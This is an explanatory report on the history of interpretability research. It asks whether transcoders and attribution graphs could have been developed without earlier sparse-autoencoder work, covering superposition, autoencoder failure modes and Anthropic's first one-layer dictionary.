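# Did transcoders and attribution graphs depend on earlier sparse autoencoder work?

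## The question and the tools it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network computes its outputs. For language models, its main tool from late 2023 was the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. By March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic were working with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, and with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features lead to one another and to the model's answer. In between, researchers had found many problems with sparse autoencoders. This report asks whether somebody could have gone directly to transcoders and attribution graphs without first finding those problems.

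### How a language model is built

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model holds a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

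A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the stream at one position and writes to the stream at another, which is how a model can use a name from three sentences back. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs to a row of neurons, passes each input through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it back. A simple choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and token $t$ as

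$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads and $1{:}t$ means all tokens up to the present one.

The plus signs make circuit analysis possible. Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can find how strongly one component feeds a later one by multiplying the output weights of the first by the input weights of the second, even with many layers in between. This method fails for paths through the neurons, because the effect of changing a ReLU neuron's input depends on whether the neuron is already on, and so on everything else in the input. The number of neurons adds to the difficulty, since an MLP layer typically has four times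 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models of at most two layers with the MLP layers left out, and acknowledged that they had much less success with MLPs.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron in a language model's MLP layer often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to explain the layer by looking at what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

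The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active feature also looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can cut off small amounts of noise, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the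 interference.

Neurons can respond to several features even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example has four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model can assign all its probability to the right token a quarter of the time, but must otherwise split it evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The neuron that mixes features therefore gives the lower loss. This argument, along with failed attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, persuaded the group to leave the model as it was and extract features from its activations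 afterwards.

Most later work assumes that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, but this is not settled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, an October 2026 paper, is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has one hidden layer, much wider than its input, and its task is to copy. Given a vector of the model's activations, it must produce the same vector again while using only a few of its hidden units. Let $x$ be the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues compute

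$$\bar{x} = x - b_d, \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(W_e \bar{x} + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row per hidden unit. The product of that row with the input, plus a bias, gives the strength of the unit's response, and the ReLU sets negative responses to zero. The numbers in $f$ are the feature activations. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per feature, a direction of length one in activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its activation, plus a bias. Training minimises, over a dataset $X$,

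$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared error falls as the copy improves. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, so activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. A higher $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a worse copy. The common measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors to train dictionaries, as sets of learned features are usually called. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused mostly on one with 4,096.

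This loss has no term for what the model does next. An SAE identifies what is present at one place in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the basic limits of SAEs, because they decompose the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism but leave the mechanism itself to further analysis.

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a wide, sparse hidden layer, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its edges give the linear effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025)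 drew such graphs from a replacement model, which is the original model with a CLT in place of its MLP layers.

According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), SAEs, transcoders and CLTs share one encoder–decoder structure and differ only in their inputs and outputs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also treats autoencoders and transcoders as instances of a single framework. This similarity is weaker evidence about the history than it looks, because a small change to a formula can take years for anyone to think of, and a shared formula is just as compatible with transcoders having come first.

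### What goes wrong with autoencoders

Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real MLP activations with copies from their 4,096-feature dictionary, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Their largest dictionary, with a lighter penalty, kept 94.5%. The loss is greater in large models. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature dictionary inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. In a graph of features, researchers can put the missing part in an error node, so that the features and the error add up to the real activation, but the error itself remains unexplained.

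In feature splitting, one general feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of those three, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to ordinary text. Whether splitting is a fault is debatable, since a coarse and a fine description can both be correct.

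Absorption is a more serious flaw. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead and also represented the initial S. Absorption happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty in the loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, both present at strength one. Representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along the sum of the two directions reproduces the same vector with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, about 1.4$\lambda$, and the reconstruction is still exact because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on synthetic data with four known features. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they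 fired independently, but showed absorption when one fired only alongside another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

Dead latents are learned features that never activate and so waste capacity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. At set points in training, Bricken and colleagues reset their dead latents towards inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

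The remaining problem appears only when someone tries to connect features into a circuit. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the 2023 result on another one-layer model and checked how many neurons each feature involved. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were dense combinations of many neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature before an MLP layer that responds to Polish surnames. A researcher who wants to know how it affects a feature after the layer has to trace its influence through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An experiment on one sentence can show that the surname feature mattered there, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect or whether the link holds in other sentences.

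Better autoencoders would not remove this last difficulty. Even if a dictionary had no error, no dead latents and no absorption, the MLP's neurons would still lie between its features. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons. But it offers no obvious cure for absorption, because the pressure towards absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same penalty. Saying that "autoencoders went wrong" is therefore too vague an explanation for the move to transcoders unless it specifies which failure is meant.

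### Four kinds of dependence

"Depended on" is loose too. It can mean at least four things here, and the answer may well differ between them.

Transcoders depended on autoencoders for an *idea* if nobody could have thought of transcoders without autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues support this by saying that transcoders began as a variant of SAEs. Evidence against it would be a description of the same device from before autoencoders caught on, or from people who were not thinking about them. Part of the later method does have such an ancestor. Ameisen and colleagues trace their way of handling MLP layers, with attention patterns held fixed, to a generalisation that Elhage and colleagues discussed in 2021. That generalisation covers how to trace effects through a model, but does not by itself supply the sparse dictionary.

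The plain form of the question is about dependence for a *motive*, meaning that the failure of autoencoders gave researchers their reason to try something else. Papers that cite a specific failure as their reason are evidence for this dependence, and Dunefsky and colleagues do cite the density of SAE features. But researchers must also have learned something new from the failure. Elhage and colleagues had written in December 2021 that MLP layers blocked circuit analysis. If researchers already knew this, autoencoders sharpened an existing motive. A proposal for transcoders that predates the failure would be even stronger evidence against dependence.

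Transcoders may also depend on earlier SAE work for *technique*, if they train well only with methods developed on autoencoders, such as those for dealing with dead latents. Training recipes borrowed from SAE papers would support this, especially where a transcoder fails without them. The case would be weaker if a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty were good enough, or if researchers could have found the same fixes by working on transcoders from the start.

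Later work depends on earlier work for *evidence* when the earlier work's success justifies attempting it. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for a single MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. A laboratory might reasonably want to see sparse features work somewhere before training dictionaries that large for every layer at once. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason of this sort when they write that sparse coding methods, though imperfect, produced results interpretable enough to justify the study of circuits. A small early trial of transcoders that was convincing by itself would count against this kind of dependence.

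Motive is the only one of these that strictly requires autoencoders to have failed. Transcoders may well have drawn heavily on autoencoders for reasons that had little to do with those failures. Researchers build on whatever is at hand, so a citation to autoencoder work shows the route they took but is much weaker evidence about whether another was open. Dates are better evidence, and so are experiments that leave out the borrowed part.

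### Why the order matters

This question is of more than historical interest because hiring more people cannot always make up for lost time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), says a task has serial depth when each stage must be complete before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that large numbers of AI researchers would face the same limit, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In the comments on *a note about differential technological development*, an online post about research of this kind, one reader named interpretability as a field with serial parts, such as finding out how to interpret transformers at all, while another thought engineering was much easier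 to divide up. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of anything else in his essay, and noted that the business examples seemed to run to a couple of years at most. *Circuit Tracing* appeared about a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

How long work on transcoders and attribution graphs had to wait for sparse autoencoder research depends on what it needed from that research. Researchers can pick up an idea from a single paper, and one team can develop training methods on transcoders while another studies autoencoders. But if researchers could find a reason to pursue the later work only by seeing autoencoders fail, or evidence for it only by seeing them succeed, the later work had to wait. In that case, extra people could have helped only by speeding up the autoencoder work.

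## What was available before autoencoders worked on language models, 2021 to September 2023

Sparse autoencoders first produced readable features on language models in September and October 2023. Anyone trying to build transcoders without them before then would have had to use older work. Interpretability research had already produced a method for tracing linear paths through a transformer and a theory of why neurons are hard to read. The rest of the older work came from other areas of machine learning and from neuroscience.

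### Tracing paths with attention held fixed

The work of an attention head has two parts: choosing which earlier tokens to read from, and copying something from them. In the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, the output of head $h$ at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the two $W$ matrices determine what the head copies and where it writes that information, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If the shares are held fixed, the output is linear in the stream. But the shares depend nonlinearly on the stream, because they come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

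To remove this nonlinearity, the researcher imagines running the model twice. The first run records every attention share. The second run uses the recorded shares instead of computing new ones, so that $A$ becomes a table of constants. In a one-layer model without an MLP layer, the scores for the next token are then

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

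where $t_j$ marks which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns the final stream into scores. Each term is a complete path from a token to the prediction, and a researcher can study it separately. The first term can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The others connect an earlier token, the present token and a predicted one. These paths even explained some of the model's errors. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay", because it has no way to store the three-way combination.

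An appendix extends the method to MLP layers. A neuron's input is linear in the residual stream, so the same multiplication shows how much each token excites the neuron, either directly or through a given head. The neuron's effect on later components is also linear. But the activation function in between is nonlinear, so the researcher has to stop at each neuron, work out what it represents, and start a new path from there. This works if the neurons are interpretable, and most weren't. Elhage and colleagues found it easier to form hypotheses about neurons only around 5% of the way through the model. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so this was a large gap.

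In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues described this extension as "essentially the approach used in this paper". Chris Olah drafted the 2021 paper and is also an author of the 2025 one, so the judgement is well informed, although made with hindsight. Like the earlier method, the later one freezes attention, so it can trace what a head moves but cannot explain why the head attended where it did. By December 2021, researchers knew how to trace circuits between interpretable units, but they had no such units in most MLP layers.

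### The rival plan: neurons that people can read

The same group first tried to obtain these units by changing the model. In June 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers. The usual function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, acts on each neuron separately. Theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

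Large values suppress small ones, so an input of $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. A feature represented by one neuron, $(4,0,0,0)$, passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, $(1,1,1,1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. During training, this favors putting each feature on a single neuron.

Models that used the new function alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Models that also had a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, performed about as well as their baselines at sizes up to 50 billion parameters.

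To test interpretability, three of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They judged 600 neurons in the main comparison, 60 from each of ten models. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which they found such a rule rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons.

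The LayerNorm also undermined the result. The new activation function shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the LayerNorm can scale it up again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they had made some features easier to read by hiding others. They later added a warning that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to whether it has only one meaning, so the 60% figure is probably too high.

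The group had tried to prevent superposition during training because they expected that to be easier than dealing with it afterwards. Performance recovered only after features could again spread over many neurons, and they took this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. This setback was also a reason to leave models as they were and look for features after training. Anthropic's later counterexamples to training sparse models strengthened that reason, but it already existed more than a year before the first successful autoencoders on language models. The same setback could have led researchers to transcoders without developing autoencoders first.

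Researchers could still change the model itself. In a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer described a training method that gave toy models neurons with single meanings, in some cases apparently without hurting performance. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, presented in 2025, reports that MLP layers can perform competitively without any neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity, and that researchers can then identify small language-model circuits from the weights alone. This approach needs neither autoencoders nor transcoders, but it does not help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

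### A small network that imitates a larger one

*Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September 2022. Most of its experiments concern storage, such as the five features that a network squeezed into two dimensions. For transcoders, the more relevant experiment is one about computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per input, because

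$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The network had 100 input features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values with two neurons each. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. In the loss, each feature's error had 0.8 times the weight of the previous feature's.

When each feature was present all the time, or 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons began to mix features slightly. At 1%, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, and the important features tended to have their own neurons. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network made some errors because it was computing absolute values for more features than it had room to handle separately.

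Part of the mechanism is visible in the weights. One neuron might take feature A as input with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then write to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's activity is ½. B's output is then 1, which is correct, and A's output is off by only ¼. If A is 1 and B is absent, A's output is correct, but B's is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron corrects this by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into zero. B is therefore lost when both features are present, which is rare if the features are sparse.

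An exact solution for all 100 features would need 200 neurons, with only a few active at a time. The 40-neuron network is in effect a rough copy of that larger one. Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are likewise "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged this definition was slightly circular.

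This experiment was much simpler than a language model. The toy network received its 100 features on 100 separate inputs, whereas a real MLP layer reads a residual stream in which the features are probably already compressed together. Nobody knew how many features a real layer used or how sparse they were. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less sure about the details.

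### Sparse coding and the first autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues suggested sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, for a model that already has superposition. The aim is to find a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them, which is the general problem that sparse autoencoders address. Neuroscientists had used the idea since the early work of Bruno Olshausen, mainly as a model of the primary visual cortex. On images, it produces edge-like patterns that people easily recognise. The classic algorithms alternate between estimating which directions are active in each example and improving the directions. More recent ones use gradient descent and autoencoders.

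Elhage and colleagues anticipated several difficulties with this plan. The number of features was unknown. The computation would be enormous, since a large model might require taking millions of neurons over billions of tokens and finding a dictionary a thousand or more times larger. The resulting features would also be "virtual neurons", separate from the parts with which the model actually computes. This is a general form of the objection to dense features that later motivated transcoders. At least one drawback of autoencoders was therefore foreseeable in September 2022, before anyone had successfully trained one on a language model's MLP layer.

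The first trial came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company, who described it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. They made artificial activations by sparsely combining features they had invented, then trained autoencoders on these activations, using one hidden layer and an L1 penalty. Because they knew the true features, they could score each learned dictionary by averaging the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. Contrary to some initial expectations, this simple method recovered the features almost exactly.

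On real activations from a small language model, the results were inconclusive, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could not say why. The autoencoders might have been too small or undertrained. The researchers tried again in January and February 2023, and the slides in *Minor sparse coding update* show results from a language model that looked much more like those from the artificial data. But the model was tiny, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in the MLP layer they studied.

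A more convincing result came in September 2023, when Huben, Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained autoencoders on activations from the residual stream, MLP layers and attention heads. They scored the features with an automated method from OpenAI, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and then uses it to predict where the feature is active. They reported that their features located the parts of a model responsible for a chosen task more precisely than other methods did, and had predictable effects on the model's output. They concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models.

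The experiments on the model's behaviour are the stronger part of this evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality metrics for autoencoders were broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights, so a good score doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Nobody knew this in 2023, and the result of Huben and colleagues was a good reason to continue.

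### From superposition straight to a transcoder

The remaining ingredient is distillation, training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another that is already trained (the teacher). It was standard in machine learning well before 2021. The teacher provides a target output for any input, so researchers can generate as many training examples as computing resources allow. The student is usually smaller, to save computation, but it doesn't have to be. A student can also serve as a more readable stand-in for the teacher, as the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues does.

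With distillation added, somebody could have reached the transcoder in a few steps without ever thinking about autoencoders:

1. An MLP layer is a function. It takes a vector $x$ from the residual stream and returns another vector, $\text{MLP}(x)$, to add to it.
2. If the absolute-value experiment is a fair guide, this layer is a rough copy of a much wider network in which few neurons are active at a time.
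3. Nobody can observe the wider network, but its inputs and outputs should be close to those of the real layer, and anyone with access to the model can record these.
4. Distillation can therefore produce a candidate for the wider network. The student needs many more neurons than the layer and a penalty that keeps most of them off.

Written out, the student's activations and training loss are

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Ux + c)$$

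$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - (Vf + d) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

averaged over the recorded inputs, where $U$, $V$, $c$ and $d$ are the student's weights and biases. This is the transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained in 2024. It also provides the units that the 2021 framework lacked. To find how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later layer at the same token, the researcher multiplies the column of $V$ for the first by the row of $U$ for the second. If the path runs through an attention head, the head's matrices and its frozen attention share go in between.

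Everything this argument relies on existed by September 2022, including the L1 penalty, which Elhage and colleagues had suggested applying to a network's hidden activations to remove superposition from toy models. They also came close to the argument's conclusion when they wrote that someone who knew all the feature directions could "unfold" a model's activations into those of a larger model without superposition. Unfolding would give the larger model's activations on each input, but the argument above also involves training the weights that compute them.

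They recommended sparse coding with the stated aim of listing all of a model's features, because a complete list might let researchers rule out dangerous behaviour. Dictionary learning on activations is the natural tool for making such a list. Someone whose main aim was to follow a computation through an MLP layer would have had more reason to imitate the layer, and the 2021 paper had already called its limited success with those layers a major weakness. When Olah summarised the follow-up work to that paper in February 2023, he listed the Conjecture report, an alternative theory based on polytopes, and an attempt to find feature directions by decomposing weight matrices, but no attempt to train a wide, sparse imitation of an MLP layer. One person's list can't prove that nobody had thought of it, but the omission suggests that the step was less obvious then than it looks now.

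The argument also has weak points. The second step relies on a toy experiment and on a hypothesis that had only circumstantial evidence from real models. The fourth step is weak because many different networks can compute nearly the same function. A student that matches the layer's outputs may compute them differently, and a sparsity penalty favours the sparsest solution, which need not be the one the layer uses. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still had to check for this by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects matched their graphs.

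The largest gap was in the evidence that people would be able to understand the student's neurons. Until 2023, nobody had shown that a large, learned dictionary for a language model would consist mostly of features that people could understand. The only published attempt with a sparse autoencoder, in December 2022, had been inconclusive. It was still reasonable to hope that the neurons would be understandable, because sparse coding had produced readable patterns from images, and related methods had found some interpretable structure in word embeddings and in the activations of neural networks.

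Transcoders might have filled this gap instead of autoencoders. The absolute-value network could have been a first test, since the right answer there is a known set of 200 neurons. After that, a trial on the tiny language model of early 2023 would probably have taken about as many resources as the autoencoder trial did. But a failure would have been harder to diagnose. Sharkey and colleagues struggled to explain their first result on a language model even though their method had just worked on artificial data. With a transcoder, they would also have had to consider that the layer might not be imitating a sparse network at all.

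## The first language-model dictionaries and the first transcoder proposals, October 2023 to January 2024

After *Toy Models of Superposition* came out in September 2022, Anthropic's interpretability group worked on both training sparse models and dictionary learning. By October 2023 it had given up on sparse training and had a mostly interpretable dictionary for a small language model. Within about three months, two groups had trained and briefly described transcoders.

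### Why the group stopped training sparse models

Brian Chen's experiments settled the question. He trained models whose neurons typically fired alone, so that no concept could be spread over several of them, and still found neurons with more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues published the simplest explanation, a calculation in which a neuron that fires for two features gives a lower loss than a neuron that fires for one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short research notes from that January, added two stranger cases.

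One came from a one-layer model that Chen had trained with a penalty on active neurons. A neuron that rarely fired responded to three unrelated kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron's activity distinguished them, yet the model made sensible predictions for each, because its predictions depend on the sum of the MLP output and everything else in the residual stream, including information about the current token. The neuron's meaning therefore depended on something outside the layer. This is a bigger problem for understanding MLP layers one at a time than ordinary superposition, which stays inside the layer.

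To rule out this effect, the group trained another one-layer model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. This change greatly reduced performance, and neurons still did not have single meanings. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after a weak firing and "acy" after a strong one.

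A single number can carry several meanings in this way because the model's output is a softmax of linear functions. Suppose that a neuron's activation $x$ is 1 for feature A, 2 for feature B and 3 for feature C, and that the scores for the three matching predictions are $(x,\ 3x-3,\ 5x-8)$. The scores are then

$$x=1:\ (1,\,0,\,-3) \qquad x=2:\ (2,\,3,\,2) \qquad x=3:\ (3,\,6,\,7)$$

A scores highest, then B, then C, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes each prediction almost certain. Most interpretability methods treat a stronger activation as more of the same thing, so they would misinterpret such a neuron.

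Bricken and colleagues blamed the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gave to the right token, and a model can often get a lower loss by representing many features ambiguously. Under squared error, giving each unit one meaning can be equally good or better. Their autoencoder used squared error, so they expected it to avoid this ambiguity. But a transcoder also trains on squared error, so this reasoning can't explain why the group chose autoencoders.

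### A dictionary for a one-layer model

The group first tried dictionary learning on small networks that classify handwritten digits, which it expected to be easier than language models. These networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many features looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, and each template raised the score of the right digit. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the network used these templates or whether the method had simply grouped similar images. To get a low reconstruction error, they needed either about as many features as images or many active features per image. Anthropic reported that the problem was harder than expected and that the team eventually moved straight to language models. A transcoder project that began with small image classifiers might well have stalled at the same point.

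Bricken and colleagues used a language model with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, and trained a second copy from a different random start for comparison. The autoencoder worked on the neurons' activations after the ReLU. One-layer models take little compute and probably have fewer features to find. A feature's effect on the next-token scores is also almost linear in these models, so a researcher can see which tokens it makes more likely by multiplying its direction by the MLP layer's output weights and then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores.

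Because the model had only one MLP layer, its features did not have to pass through a later one to reach the output. The paper could therefore include some basic circuit analysis without the obstacle that transcoders remove. In a deeper model, the same multiplication gives only a feature's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

The group also tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred an autoencoder for two reasons. It scales easily to billions of examples, and the classic methods might be too strong, because they could recover features that the model itself can't access. An autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition. By 2023 the group was already training wide, sparse MLPs alongside the model's own, and had chosen them partly for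 this resemblance. To get a transcoder, it only had to train one of them to predict the layer's output from its input. The paper's long list of future work includes larger models, better sparsity penalties and attention layers, but not this step.

### How the researchers judged the features

The group looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working but didn't find one. It tried measuring the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but this didn't correspond to how interpretable the features were. It relied instead on inspecting features by hand, the reconstruction error, how often features fired, and toy problems with known answers.

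The evidence was detailed for a few features. One fired mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Activating the feature raised the probability of Arabic characters. No neuron matched this feature. When the researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic script only once. The second copy of the model had a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

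Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoided the weakness of the group's 2022 neuron study. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text on which the unit fired and the tokens it made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron. The sample had only 162 features and neurons in total, and Jermyn was the only judge. But a gap that large is unlikely to come from chance, and features also did better in an automated test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to guess which of a set of tokens the unit promoted. Claude was right 74% of the time for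 features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

In another automated test, the researchers shuffled the weights of the trained transformer, trained an autoencoder on the result, and asked Claude to predict when the autoencoder's features would fire. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on one particular token, which makes them trivial to explain. Jermyn's scores, which also took account of effects on the output, were higher for the real model. The automated result, reported in the appendix of the first major paper, was a precursor to the 2025 finding that standard metrics barely distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

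Bricken and colleagues gave the most weight to evidence from the features' effects on the model's output, because the autoencoder was trained only on the MLP activations. If a feature that fires on Arabic also promotes Arabic characters, this looks like independent confirmation. With a transcoder, some of this independence would be lost, because a transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output. Autoencoders were in this respect the better choice for a first demonstration, although a researcher could still test a transcoder's features by changing the original model.

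### The faults in the first dictionary

The main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and seemed to be by-products of training. The group left both kinds, about 11% of the dictionary, out of its analysis.

A repair procedure reduced the number of dead features. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, the researchers looked for features that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss. They then set the feature's direction to match that input. They made the new encoder weights only a fifth of the usual length so that the revived feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others. The procedure worked better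 than doing nothing or resetting the weights at random, but the loss jumped each time, and training broke down if they did it too often. Within months, Anthropic replaced it with a method called ghost grads, and later changed its mind about that method too.

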